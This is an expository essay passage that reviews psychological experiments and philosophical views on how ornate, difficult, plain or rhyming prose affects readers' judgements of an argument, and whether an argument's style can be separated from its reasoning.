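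Armstrong (1989), in *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals*, later proposed a threshold to explain this. Writing has to be difficult enough to look like science, but making it more difficult than that doesn't help. The threshold may also reconcile his results with professors and Oppenheimer's with students. Oppenheimer chose his sociology abstract because it had the highest proportion of long words among 25, and readers still rated the simplified version 4.9 out of 7 for difficulty. The simplified version probably still looked academic after losing some needless long words, and personal statements don't have to look academic.

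Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether irrelevant mathematics affects how readers judge research. He asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One described food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other the job prospects of ex-prisoners. He added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to one of the two, chosen at random. The sentence included an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

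| Area of the reader's degree | Readers | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

More experience of reading research didn't weaken the effect, which was at least as strong in people who had read over 100 reports as in people who had read 10 to 100. The 69 readers with scientific degrees showed no sign of it, but the group was too small to rule out a slight effect. The added sentence also told readers that the researchers had built a model. A reader who couldn't follow the equation might reasonably have taken the model as a sign of extra work. Her trust in the abstract would still have been mistaken, but it wouldn't have come simply from being impressed by symbols.

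Eriksson connects his result with the guru effect, which the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber described in 2010. It is the tendency of readers to think something is profound because they have failed to understand it. A reader who trusts that an author is worth reading assumes that a puzzling sentence has a point. The harder she has to work to find the point, the more important she expects it to be, and if she can't find one she blames herself. Other admirers do the same, and each takes the others' devotion as further evidence that the author is deep.

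A physics student who can't follow her textbook can reasonably assume that it makes sense. But her difficulty isn't evidence that it does, because an empty text by an author she trusted would puzzle her just as much. To tell whether the text is deep or empty, she needs other evidence, such as a prediction that came true or a plain restatement that experts accept.

### Rhyme as a reason

Rhyme gives a cleaner test of ornament because an experimenter can remove it by changing one word. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings and made two unrhymed versions of each. "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies" and "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students each rated how accurately ten rhyming and twenty unrhymed sayings described human behaviour. On a 9-point scale, the rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the two unrhymed versions 5.15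 and 5.33. Afterwards, all 60 students denied that rhyming sayings were more accurate.

The students found the rhymed and unrhymed versions equally easy to understand. This is some evidence against ease of reading as the explanation, and the researchers suggest instead that readers treat beauty as a sign of truth. They named the study after Keats, who wrote that beauty is truth, and they quote Nietzsche, who thought that even the wisest people sometimes consider an idea truer because it has a metrical form.

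Some of the rewritten versions changed the meaning. "Variety prevents satiety" became "Variety prevents complacency", and "a deer in season" became "a deer being hunted". In a pilot test, 20 people saw no difference in meaning between the versions, but some of the gap in accuracy may still arise because the rewritten versions were worse statements.

The follow-up study, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), found that the advantage of rhyme shrank when researchers warned readers to distinguish a saying's poetic form from its content. Readers can therefore correct for ornament to some extent when reminded.

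### Which of these findings stand

The effect of repetition on judged truth is by far the best established of these results, and rhyme comes next. In *Rhyme as reason* (2023), a conference paper, readers judged rhyming couplets more meaningful than unrhymed versions. Eye-tracking showed no general gain in reading ease, although the time readers spent on the rhyme words accounted for part of the effect. PsyPost's *Expressions such as all for one, one for all are perceived as more accurate* describes a similar advantage for phrases that repeat their terms in reverse order. This is decent evidence that a pleasing form makes a short saying seem truer, but it doesn't show that a page of ornate argument gains in the same way.

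Armstrong's experiment has some support from a 1984 study by Tracy and Lee in which, he reports, business students also rated harder passages as more competent. Comparisons between journals give weaker support. Armstrong found a correlation of 0.67 between reading difficulty and prestige among ten management journals. But when Hartley, Trueman and Meadows pooled several such comparisons in 1988, weighting each by its sample size, the correlation between reading ease and prestige was only −0.05. Armstrong preferred an unweighted average of −0.24, which supports his hypothesis more strongly.

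There seems to be no published direct replication of Oppenheimer's findings on long words or Eriksson's on equations. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt to replicate a related claim, that trivial graphs and formulas make an advertisement more persuasive. Eriksson's overall result was clearer than most of Oppenheimer's and came from a larger sample, but I would treat both sets of findings as plausible and unconfirmed. None of these experiments varied vagueness by itself.

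### Orwell's claim

In his 1946 essay "Politics and the English Language", George Orwell argued that bad prose not only misleads readers but also damages the writer's own thinking. Politicians who have villages bombed and their inhabitants driven out can call it "pacification", so that neither they nor their listeners picture what happened. A writer who strings together ready-made phrases doesn't have to decide what he means, because the phrases already have a rough meaning. Orwell compared this to a man who drinks because he feels a failure and then fails more completely because he drinks.

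Euphemism is good evidence that bad prose conceals, but the claim that bad prose also causes bad thinking is harder to test. An experimenter would have to make some people write in stock phrases and others write plainly, then compare how well each group reasoned about a new problem. Otherwise, bad prose and bad thinking could occur together merely because muddled people write muddled sentences. The Daily Princetonian's *On erudite vernacular, i.e. big words* (2006) treated Oppenheimer's result as support for Orwell's rule against using a long word where a short one will do. But that result is about how clever a writer seems, while Orwell was mainly worried about how well the writer thinks.

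### Purple prose as a cue

Ornate writing helps a reader spot bad arguments only if it is more common among them than among good ones. In the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius set out a whole system of physics in elaborate verse, which he compared to the honey that doctors smear on the rim of a cup so that children will drink bitter medicine. He argued that matter consists of particles too small to see, since wet clothes dry in the sun although nobody sees the water leave. That was a good argument, given what his readers could know. He also argued that the sun is about as big as it looks. The verse is equally grand in both places, so a reader who judged the arguments by their style would have to accept both or reject both.

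Taste also varies. Some of Cicero's contemporaries thought his style bloated, but later schoolmasters made it the model of good Latin. An image that nobody would notice in a funeral speech looks absurd in a laboratory report. In imperial China, candidates for the civil service had to build the main sections of their "eight-legged" essays out of parallel passages. Where a convention requires ornament from everyone, ornament doesn't help readers tell good arguments from bad ones. A reader of a translation may also be judging the translator. Oppenheimer's students thought Descartes less intelligent in the harder of two English translations.

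Difficulty is also an unreliable sign of bad work, because some good work is hard to read. Oppenheimer cites a study by Pennebaker and King in which students who used more long words had higher test scores and exam grades, though his own readers inferred the reverse. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (2024) compared the wording of studies with the outcomes of 299 attempts to repeat them. Studies whose findings were replicated tended to have confident, detailed and complex language. A replicable finding can still appear in an unsound argument, but a reader who took complexity as a warning would have tended to distrust the studies that were replicated.

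Rasmus Berg, a student in Ludvig Holberg's comedy *Erasmus Montanus*, written in the 1720s, would defeat any test that judges an argument by its style. The Norwegian journal Psykologtidsskriftet mentions him in its account of Oppenheimer's experiments. He comes home from Copenhagen with a Latin name and tries to impress people with foreign words. He argues that his mother is a stone because a stone can't fly and neither can she. He also says that the Earth is round, but the villagers can't stand him and insist that it is flat.

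Vagueness is a better sign of a weak argument than ornament or difficulty, and it is a fault in the argument when it affects a premise that the conclusion depends on. A reader can check for it by asking what would make the premise false. A sudden change in how ornate the prose is will probably be more informative than the general level of ornament. If an author writes plainly about the costs of a policy but uses imagery for its benefits, the reader should look for evidence of the benefits. Comparing passages by the same author removes most differences of period and taste. It also fits Horace's original complaint, which was about ornate passages that don't match the rest of the work.

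### What plain prose can hide

Plainness is also a way of persuading, because a plain writer can seem to have no agenda. Aristotle advised speakers to hide their art and seem to talk naturally, because listeners are as wary of obvious artifice as they are of doctored wine. Shakespeare's Mark Antony tells the Roman crowd that he is no orator, only a plain blunt man, in the middle of the speech that turns them against Caesar's killers.

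It is uncertain how much plain wording adds to a statement's credibility. In 2010 Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke found that 46 people judged concretely worded statements truer than abstract ones, with a standardised effect of 0.48. Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment in the laboratory and online and found effects of only 0.11 or less. Concrete wording is just one part of a plain style, but the result is a reason not to assume that every feature of good prose persuades.

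Orwell thought that if a writer simplified his English, any stupid remark he made would be obvious even to himself. This is true of some stupid remarks, but most people would pass over the false sentence "no mammal has scales", plain as it is. Plain prose can also hide a missing premise, as in "The cameras went up in March. By June, thefts had halved. The cameras work." This argument assumes that nothing else changed between March and June. The short sentences make the gap harder to notice because each is easy to accept and the next follows at once. Euphemisms can be plain too, as when "We let forty people go" makes dismissing them sound like a kindness.

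Simplifying can also remove the qualifications that made a claim true. "People in this study who drank coffee had slightly fewer heart attacks" becomes "Coffee prevents heart attacks", a shorter and clearer claim that the study doesn't support. Armstrong made his passages easier partly by cutting words he thought unnecessary, generally adverbs and adjectives, and he saw no change in the content. But adverbs and adjectives include qualifiers such as "probably" and "small", so some of the professors who marked down the easy versions may have been right to miss the words he cut.

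## How far readers' verdicts follow content and how far style

The ratings in Armstrong's experiment don't show whether the professors were reacting to the loss of the qualifications he had cut or expected research to be hard to read. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the reasons in a text separately from everything else that might impress a reader, and compare the effects. Social psychologists have run many such experiments since the late 1970s, often to test a theory called the elaboration likelihood model.

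### When readers weigh the reasons

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who developed the model, use "elaboration" to mean thinking about the reasons in a message, for instance by comparing them with what one already knows or looking for objections. How much a reader elaborates depends on her motivation and ability. She has a motive to think hard about a proposal to close her own child's school, for example, but she also needs enough time and background knowledge to do so.

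A reader with both the motivation and the ability to weigh an argument takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, forming her opinion by thinking through the reasons. If she lacks either, she takes the peripheral route and relies on cues, such as the author's job title or the number of arguments. Most reading falls somewhere between the two. A pleasant style may therefore serve as a cue for a reader in a hurry and also help a careful reader follow the steps.

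The standard experiment varies both the strength of the arguments and how much the issue affects the reader. In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman gave students strong or weak arguments for making everyone pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They told some students that the exam might start the following year and others that it might start in ten years, after they had left. They attributed the proposal to either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school. The students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, and the others mainly to the source.

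*The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009) used the same topic, with repetition as the cue. In the first experiment, 39 women at the University of California, Santa Barbara read arguments for a comprehensive exam, either at their own university or at Miami University. Each woman saw only weak arguments or only strong ones, then rated her agreement with four she had already seen and four new ones.

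| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | Weak arguments | Strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Exam proposed at another university | 3.34 | 5.01 |
| Exam proposed at the reader's own university | 3.27 | 4.74 |

Students with nothing at stake favoured the strong arguments by at least as wide a margin as students who might have to take the exam. But involvement changed the effect of repetition. Among students with nothing at stake, agreement averaged 3.78 for new arguments and 4.57 for repeated ones, and weak arguments gained about as much as strong ones. Among students who might have to take the exam, repetition raised agreement with strong arguments from 4.32 to 5.17 but did not change agreement with weak ones.

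This fits the idea that readers who care about an issue are harder to sway with a cue, but it doesn't support the idea that other readers ignore the reasons. Each group had only about ten women, so the exact differences are unreliable. The women also rated the arguments one at a time, which probably made even uninvolved women pay more attention than they would when skimming a newspaper.

### What makes an argument "strong"

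Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments by testing them on other students. They kept the arguments that produced mostly favourable thoughts as "strong" and those that produced mostly unfavourable thoughts as "weak". Moons and colleagues follow them in defining strong arguments as "ones whose content, when considered, triggers favorable reactions".

In 1995 Daniel O'Keefe and Sally Jackson objected that experiments built this way can't show that readers recognise good reasoning. If a researcher selects arguments because they persuade people who think about them, it is no surprise when they do so again in the experiment. Students who didn't know how long colds last would probably rate as strong the argument that tablets cured a cold because the cold went away within a week.

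A defender of the model can reply that the pretested arguments are a tool for measuring thought. If a group of readers responds very differently to the strong and weak versions, its members must have paid attention to the content. Petty and Cacioppo used the arguments this way, and admitted that they had largely left aside what makes an argument convincing. The reply is fair, and the finding about involvement stands, because nothing in the definition of "strong" guarantees that students who expect to take an exam will attend to the arguments more than students who don't. But anyone who makes this reply also concedes O'Keefe and Jackson's main point, because a reader can think hard about an argument and still think badly.

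Another reply is that the strong arguments really were better. In the original exam experiments, the strong arguments relied on statistics and the weak ones more on personal opinions and single examples. But they may have differed in more than evidence. Vössing (2023), in *Argument-stretching*, describes work by Areni and Lutz and by Petty and Wegener that divides an argument's persuasiveness into how desirable the promised result is and how likely it seems. Even with no evidence for either claim, students may prefer "the exam will raise your salary" to "the exam will let the university compare itself with its rivals" simply because they would like more money.

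The political scientist John Zaller, whom Vössing quotes, also objected that these experiments usually compare exceptionally good arguments with obviously bad ones, whereas most arguments in real politics are at least fairly plausible. Readers who can tell the extremes apart may do much worse when comparing two ordinary newspaper columns.

### Whether readers recognise fallacies

One way out of the circle is to take the standard of quality from a theory of argument and then ask whether ordinary people agree with it. Van Eemeren, Garssen and their colleague Bert Meuffels did this between 1996 and 2008, using the pragma-dialectical rules for reasonable discussion. They wrote short dialogues in which a speaker broke a rule, along with similar dialogues in which nobody did, and asked people without training in argumentation to rate the speaker's contribution from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very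 reasonable). Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, give the scores for 24 fallacies. These are nine of them:

| What the speaker does | Score with the fallacy | Score for a comparable fair move |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens the other speaker directly | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Treats a claim as proved because nobody has disproved it | 2.56 | 5.56 |
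| Argues that a claim is true because many people believe it | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Insults the opponent | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Relies on a false analogy | 3.14 | 4.74 |
| Predicts a slide into disaster without good grounds | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| Appeals to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |
| Argues that a claim must be true because the alternative would be undesirable | 3.92 | 4.39 |
| Dismisses a criticism because the critic is inconsistent ("you too") | 4.45 | 5.29 |

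Only the "you too" reply scored above the midpoint of 4, and people found even that unreasonable in a scientific discussion. In repeat studies, the team tested people in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia as well as the Netherlands.

The scores for threats and insults are weak evidence of how well people judge reasoning, since anyone can object to a threat without examining an argument. The low scores for appeals to popularity and ignorance are better evidence, because a speaker can make both politely. People had more trouble with the argument from undesirable alternatives, which closely resembles a legitimate proof that establishes a claim by showing that its denial leads to something false. Showing that the denial leads to something undesirable doesn't prove the claim, yet the scores for the two forms differed by less than half a point.

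The researchers also deliberately chose clear examples and avoided controversial subjects, so that they could test people's standards without testing their ability to spot violations. They covered only four of the ten rules and left out the Standpoint Rule, which prohibits straw men.

A fallacy is harder to recognise when the speaker words it like a legitimate argument. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2014), in *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated*, tested threats that sounded like friendly advice. In one of their open threats, an employee who wants a promotion tells his employer that he knows about the employer's "creative" tax returns. In one of the disguised threats, an actress complains that her costume makes her look fat, and the stage manager advises her just to wear it, since looking for another leading actress would be a nuisance.

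The team gave 42 dialogues to 93 Dutch secondary-school pupils. The pupils rated the disguised threats near the midpoint of the scale, 1.58 points higher than the open ones. A second experiment with 128 older students and new dialogues also found a significant difference. *For your own good* (2026) reports that a replication in China confirmed the result. Van Eemeren and Garssen describe similar results for insults that look like legitimate criticism of someone posing as an expert.

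Wording may not explain the whole difference, because the disguised and open threats came from different conversations and a disguised threat is also more ambiguous. The stage manager might sincerely be warning the actress that the director is losing patience. A reader who can't tell may be right to give a middling score, though that doubt is enough to let a speaker get away with a threat.

### Doubtful reasons and no reasons

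Vössing studied a subtler fault he calls argument-stretching, which means claiming that a policy will achieve a goal when this is somewhat doubtful but not a plain lie. In each of his three experiments, German participants read a mock newspaper article about a politician who had voted for a European tax. The politician justified his vote with either a claim that people tended to find fairly accurate, such as that the tax would strengthen European identity, or one they found more doubtful, such as that it would promote free markets. Participants then rated the politician and the tax from 0 to 100.

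| Experiment | Participants | Loss of support for the politician from a stretched argument | Loss of support for the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 332 | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| 2 (representative sample) | 1,306 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 (article included an opponent of the tax) | 348 | 7.7 | 1.3 (not significant) |

Vössing calls the doubtful arguments "slightly invalid", though not in the logical sense. He measured how accurate participants thought the claims were, and they rated the stretched ones 7 to 15 points lower out of 100. The experiments therefore show that readers penalise reasons they find doubtful, but not that those reasons were worse. O'Keefe and Jackson's objection applies here too. The arguments also named different goals, and some readers may care more about European identity than about free markets, although the effects remained when Vössing controlled for support for the goals.

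In the second experiment, participants who read that the politician had given no explanation rated him 10.2 points lower, and the tax 8.4 points lower, than participants who read a stretched argument. Adding these figures to the losses in the table shows that a more credible argument raised the politician's rating by about 16 points and the tax's by about 15, compared with no argument. The stretched argument produced more than half of each gain. Some of the gap may be a penalty for evasiveness, because the article pointed out the missing explanation, which readers might not otherwise have noticed.

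In meta-analyses of earlier experiments, published in 1997 and 1998, O'Keefe found that messages were on average slightly more persuasive when they stated their conclusion outright, and when they spelled out the support for it, for example by identifying their sources. These results count against the old advice that an audience will be more convinced if it is left to draw the conclusion itself.

His 1999 meta-analysis found that messages that raised and refuted objections were more persuasive than messages that ignored them, while raising objections without answering them tended to make messages less persuasive. This may help explain why fair restatements without a rebuttal brought no gain in Younis's experiments.

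Writers therefore don't seem to lose readers by stating and defending a case openly, and doing so makes the argument easier to check. But a dishonest writer can gain in the same way, because readers who are reassured by the name of a source and don't look it up are relying on a cue.

### What readers already believe

The fallacy experiments had good reason to avoid controversial subjects, because readers' existing beliefs can affect how they rate an argument. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, participants first gave their opinions on eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated an argument for each claim. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that in all three of the study's experiments, existing beliefs affected ratings more than the quality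 of the arguments did.

Some of this influence is reasonable. Suppose an engineer reads an argument that a machine can run for ever without fuel, and can't immediately find the mistake. She has excellent evidence that the conclusion is false, so if the reasoning is valid, she should conclude that at least one premise is false. Govier's standard of cogency allows for this, because it requires the premises to be acceptable to the audience. But the engineer's knowledge doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so it would be a mistake for her to call the reasoning invalid only because she rejects the conclusion.

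*Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* separates the two influences more cleanly. Its three experiments, with 3,000 participants in total, varied how logical an argument about climate change was independently of which side it supported. In neutral settings, prior beliefs affected people's judgements most, and logical quality had a smaller effect. Placing the arguments in a hostile partisan exchange made people harsher towards arguments for their own view rather than more partisan. A short warning that an argument might contain a fallacy helped people tell weak arguments from strong ones.

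The warnings seem to help because they tell readers what to look for. General advice to think harder may help less. In *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy* (2022), an experiment on textbook fallacies, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri found that people told to think analytically took longer but didn't change their minds more often. In *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2025), Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen tracked the mouse movements of 249 people as they judged arguments whose strength the researchers had set by established criteria of sound argument. People made more mistakes when an argument's strength conflicted with their beliefs, but in those cases their right answers took about as long as their wrong ones and involved as much hesitation.

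This complicates the simplest reading of the elaboration likelihood model, in which careful readers follow the reasons and hasty ones follow cues. Some people apparently see at once that an argument for their own side is bad, while others spend just as long on it and miss the fault. Petty and Cacioppo can accommodate this, because they allow that thinking can be biased and that ability matters as well as effort. In that case, though, the time a reader spends on an argument is a poor guide to how well she has judged it.

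### Debates and editorials

Experiments with invented arguments don't show what happens when skilled people argue at length. In *Winning on the Merits* (2017), Lu Wang and colleagues studied 118 public debates. The audience voted before and after each debate, and the side that gained more support won. The researchers' statistical model predicted the winner from the speakers' linguistic style and the topics each side raised, allowing a topic to be stronger for one side than for the other. In a death penalty debate, for example, the execution of innocent people is likely to be a strong topic for abolitionists and an awkward one for their opponents.

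The model predicted 66% of the winners from style alone and 74% from content and style together, a difference of about nine debates out of 118. The researchers concluded that winning sides tended to have stronger arguments, but the model had no separate measure of soundness. It inferred a topic's strength from patterns in debates whose winners were known, so a misleading topic that audiences liked would also count as strong. The study is evidence that what debaters talk about matters as well as how they talk, but it leaves open whether the better-reasoned side wins.

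In a 2020 paper, Roxanne El Baff and colleagues used computer models to test whether content or style better predicted readers' responses to *New York Times* editorials. Liberal and conservative readers had said whether each editorial challenged their view, reinforced it or had no effect. For liberals, style predicted these answers better than content did. Style seemed to have no effect on conservatives, perhaps because they had already made up their minds about a liberal newspaper.

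These results don't show that liberals care more about style than about reasons. The program represented content by the words and short phrases in an editorial, which can't show whether the premises support the conclusion. Its measures of style included how often the editorial used different kinds of evidence, such as statistics and anecdotes, which many people would call content. The readers also reported the effect on themselves, and people don't always know what has influenced them.

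### Whether trained raters keep the qualities apart

Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) proposed scoring arguments separately for cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, and researchers in computational argumentation have used the scheme widely since. Cogency means the same as it does for Govier. Effectiveness is success in persuading the intended audience, which the scheme links to clarity, credibility, emotional appeal, appropriate style and the order of the points. Reasonableness is how much the argument helps settle the issue, which includes answering objections a reader could expect. An essay that refuted a straw man might be effective and still score badly for reasonableness.

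Three experts in the field scored 320 short texts from online debates on each of these three qualities, from 1 to 3, and gave each text an overall score. The scores for the three qualities rose and fell together, and each had a correlation of roughly 0.8 with the overall score, which means that each accounts for about 64% of the variation in the overall score.

Real arguments may combine these qualities, since somebody who reasons carefully often writes clearly and thinks of objections too. But the annotators may also have formed a general impression of each text and let it affect every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. Each annotator's scores for the three qualities were closely linked, yet agreement between annotators was only moderate. If the qualities went together only because of the texts, one would expect different annotators to agree about which texts had them, so this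 pattern suggests that general impressions affected the scores. The coarse scale may explain part of the disagreement, however, because two people with nearly the same opinion can still choose different numbers.

The annotators had relevant training, written definitions and time to think. An ordinary reader who calls an essay "well argued" has probably separated its reasoning from its style less thoroughly than they did.

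### How much weight reasons get

How much of a reader's verdict comes from content depends on which arguments an experimenter compares, so no single percentage can express it. Content will seem to matter enormously if the weak arguments are absurd, but not at all if the arguments are all about equally good, however carefully people read.

Comparisons within one experiment are more informative. In the exam study by Moons and colleagues, strong arguments raised ratings by about a point and a half on a 7-point scale compared with weak ones, roughly twice the effect of repetition on uninvolved readers. But in the study by Seremeta and colleagues, a reply's politics affected participants' verdicts far more than whether it contained a straw man. On present evidence, a reader's politics usually distort her verdict on an argument more than the argument's style does.

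Reasons probably influence a reader's verdict most when the question affects her, she knows something about it, she has no settled opinion, and any fault in the argument is easy to see. A parent choosing between two local schools may meet all these conditions, but hardly anyone reading a column about a famous political dispute does.

Style probably influences readers most when the arguments are close in quality. If ten applicants for a research grant all give plausible reasons for funding, a tired reviewer who can't decide between those reasons may rank the applications by how well they are written.

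## Whether style can be removed from an argument

The tired reviewer could ask a colleague to turn each application into a plain list of reasons, and then rank the lists. That would be fair only if the lists kept everything relevant to whether a project deserves the money. Logicians usually assume that such a list can be written, while theorists of rhetoric and literature have often denied it. Others accept that style and reasoning are different, but think that improving one tends to improve the other, or that anyone who argues has to attend to both at once.

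### The thought and its colouring

In papers from 1892 onwards, the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the thought a sentence expresses, which can be true or false, from the sentence's colouring, which is whatever else the words convey. In Frege's view, "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought, although a speaker who says "cur" also shows contempt for the dog. "Alfred has still not come" hints that somebody expects Alfred, but the sentence is true as long as he hasn't come, even if nobody expects him.

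Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege’s theory of colouring*, draws out a consequence that Frege didn't spell out. If colouring never affects whether a sentence is true, then two sentences that differ only in colouring are logically equivalent, and the same conclusions follow from both. So a paraphrase that keeps every thought in a valid argument is valid too.

Some words that look like mere style are part of what an argument claims. A practical check is to ask whether the plain version could be true while the original was false. For example, a critic might replace "liar" with "someone who tends to mislead people". A confused guide who sends tourists the wrong way tends to mislead people, but he isn't a liar, so the replacement changes the premise.

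A hint can also hide a missing premise, as the common hearth did in the argument for opening the library on Sundays. In "The cur howled all night, so its owner should get rid of it", replacing "cur" with "dog" makes a reader more likely to notice that the argument has no premise about when an owner should give up a dog.

Reports of other people's opinions are harder to paraphrase. It seems that someone can believe that dogs are adorable without believing that curs are adorable, and Sander leaves this problem open. This problem matters when checking for straw men. If the mayor tells the council that the residents' association "wants a veto for the town's busybodies", the contempt in "busybodies" is his own, but a careless paraphrase could attribute it to the association or lose it. It is safer to find the association's exact words before rewording anything.

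The philosopher David Kaplan has claimed that colouring can affect what follows from a sentence. On his view, "Kaplan was promoted" follows from "That damn Kaplan was promoted", but not the other way round. Even if he is right, an argument whose conclusion concerns only the promotion is no weaker without "damn". Frege himself allowed that what counts as essential "depends on one's purpose", and that something a logician can ignore may matter most to someone interested in the beauty of language.

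### Wording and the audience

Descartes proposed to treat anything merely plausible as almost false. In *The New Rhetoric*, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca (1969) object that this leaves reason no role in the decisions people argue about, since nobody deliberates when the answer is certain. They study how speakers win or strengthen an audience's agreement, and they think no one can properly describe such an argument without considering its audience.

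They also deny that any choice of words is neutral, although some choices pass unnoticed. In certain circles in occupied Belgium, people normally called a German a *boche*, a term of abuse, so a speaker who said "German" might seem to be softening towards the enemy. Nearby words can also change how a word is understood. If a reviewer dismisses one theory as simplistic and calls the next "hardly less simple", "simple" becomes an insult, even though simplicity is usually a merit in a theory.

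A plain paraphrase still has a style. A numbered list, for example, looks impartial, and some readers will trust it for that reason. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca suggest that a restrained style may have helped the novelist André Gide promote values that shocked his readers, because people accept such values more readily when the style doesn't shock them too.

But none of this makes validity depend on wording. A Belgian who heard that a German had stolen her bicycle could infer that somebody had stolen it, whatever word her informant used for "German". Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca themselves recommend studying questions of truth and agreement separately at first, and their claims about wording mostly concern agreement.

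Their theory has more trouble explaining what makes an argument good. According to a McMaster University summary, Perelman judges an argument by the quality of the audience the speaker has in mind. The ideal is a "universal audience" of all reasonable people. But deciding whether an audience is reasonable requires knowing whether it accepts arguments for good reasons, which requires a separate account of what good reasons are.

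In *The Secret Lives of Arguments*, Tindale (2024) takes up Stephen Toulmin's distinction between an argument as a string of propositions that someone could write on a blackboard and an argument as an exchange between people. Tindale thinks theorists have to choose between these senses, and he chooses the exchange because the blackboard version leaves out the people and their circumstances.

One of Tindale's examples comes from the psychologist Alexander Luria, who questioned villagers in Soviet Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told them that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. One man answered, "I don't know; I've seen a black bear, I've never seen any others." Tindale objects to treating people who answer this way as incompetent reasoners.

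The man Luria questioned may well have been reasoning sensibly, since he had only a stranger's word for the premises and declined to vouch for what followed from them. But those premises do imply that the bears in Novaya Zemlya are white, no matter who states them or to whom. The philosopher Harvey Siegel similarly accepts that people can study arguments as means of persuasion, but objects when Tindale extends that analysis to arguments as propositions. There seems to be no need to choose between the two approaches, because the circumstances of the exchange help to explain the man's answer, while the propositions determine what follows from what Luria told him.

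### Poems and novels

In his 1947 chapter *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, the American critic Cleanth Brooks argued that a poem's structure resembles that of a ballet or a play. The structure consists of tensions that the poet sets up and resolves, and it differs from the logical structure of any statement a reader extracts from the poem. Brooks compares "So wore the night" with "Thus night passed" and says the two phrases share only their "lowest common denominator", not the full meaning of either.

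Brooks accepts that readers can extract a statement from a poem, and denies only that the statement is the poem. His view is compatible with paraphrasing arguments, even arguments in verse. A plain summary of what Lucretius wrote about wet clothes drying in the sun loses the poetry but keeps his reason for believing in invisible particles.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1983), restating a point of Cora Diamond's, argues that a novelist who refuses to simplify a character's life can show how complex moral choices are and how little a theory of them can achieve. She considers this a philosophical claim that "could not simply be paraphrased in a nonnovelistic text". The style of a treatise can imply that the complexity is reducible even while the author denies it. In *Love's Knowledge*, Nussbaum (1990) defends a kind of ethical understanding that involves emotion as well as intellect and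 gives a certain priority to seeing particular people and situations clearly.

An author's style can imply an assumption. If a traffic engineer lists pollution, journey times and the loss of an old market in one column, all valued in pounds, he is treating them as exchangeable, whether or not he says so. But a critic who notices this can state the assumption as "A large enough saving in journey times would make up for losing the market", and then dispute it.

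Nussbaum is more convincing about a reader's grounds for accepting a novelist's claim. Someone who hears only that moral choices are complex has missed the novel that might have persuaded her, much like someone who hears a scientist's conclusion without the data. But a novelist makes up the evidence, so its value depends on how true to life it is, and a reader may have to read the book to judge that.

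### Revising for sound

In *Good Writing*, the essayist Paul Graham (2025) treats sounding good and being right as different but connected qualities. When a section of his first book ran a line over the page during layout, he would rewrite it to be a line shorter, and to his surprise he always preferred the result. He compares this to shaking a bin full of objects. The shakes are arbitrary, but gravity stops the objects from packing less tightly, so any change packs them more tightly. Similarly, he says, a writer who has to rewrite an awkward passage will never accept a version that is less true.

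Graham adds that writers are their own first readers. He rereads some passages 50 or 100 times, and notices mistakes more easily when the prose flows. While revising this essay, he was annoyed by some phrases that repeated the previous paragraph, and found that the repetition came from a problem in his ideas.

Revising for style can plausibly improve a careful writer's argument, but the writer's judgement is fallible. Someone who doesn't realise that "slightly" matters to a claim will cut it to save a line. Sentences also seem truer when they are easy to read or repeated, so a writer who has polished a false sentence and reread it a hundred times may be less likely than a stranger to catch the mistake. It would take an experiment on people revising their own work to find out whether easier reading helps them catch mistakes more than familiarity misleads them.

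Graham also reports that making a sentence sound better has never forced him to express its idea less well. He thinks this shows that the two are connected, because pushing one of two unrelated qualities far enough always means sacrificing the other. But his own example of unrelated qualities is a car's speed and its colour, and a buyer can have both the fastest engine and the nicest paint. Sound and sense could therefore be unrelated even if they never conflict.

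He limits the claim to writing used to develop ideas. Someone who describes an experiment after running it, or who writes a textbook, may write badly about good ideas. The limit is sensible and explains many apparent counterexamples, such as replicated studies written in complex prose. But it makes the claim hard for readers to apply, since a finished essay rarely shows whether its author worked out the ideas while writing it.

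Graham admits that an eloquent liar can write something beautiful and false. He thinks the liar does it by almost believing the falsehood and then reasoning from it. In his example, immigrants would be taking other people's jobs if the number of jobs in a country were fixed. He therefore weakens his claim to say only that better-sounding writing is more likely to be internally consistent. He adds that consistency and truth converge when the writer is honest.

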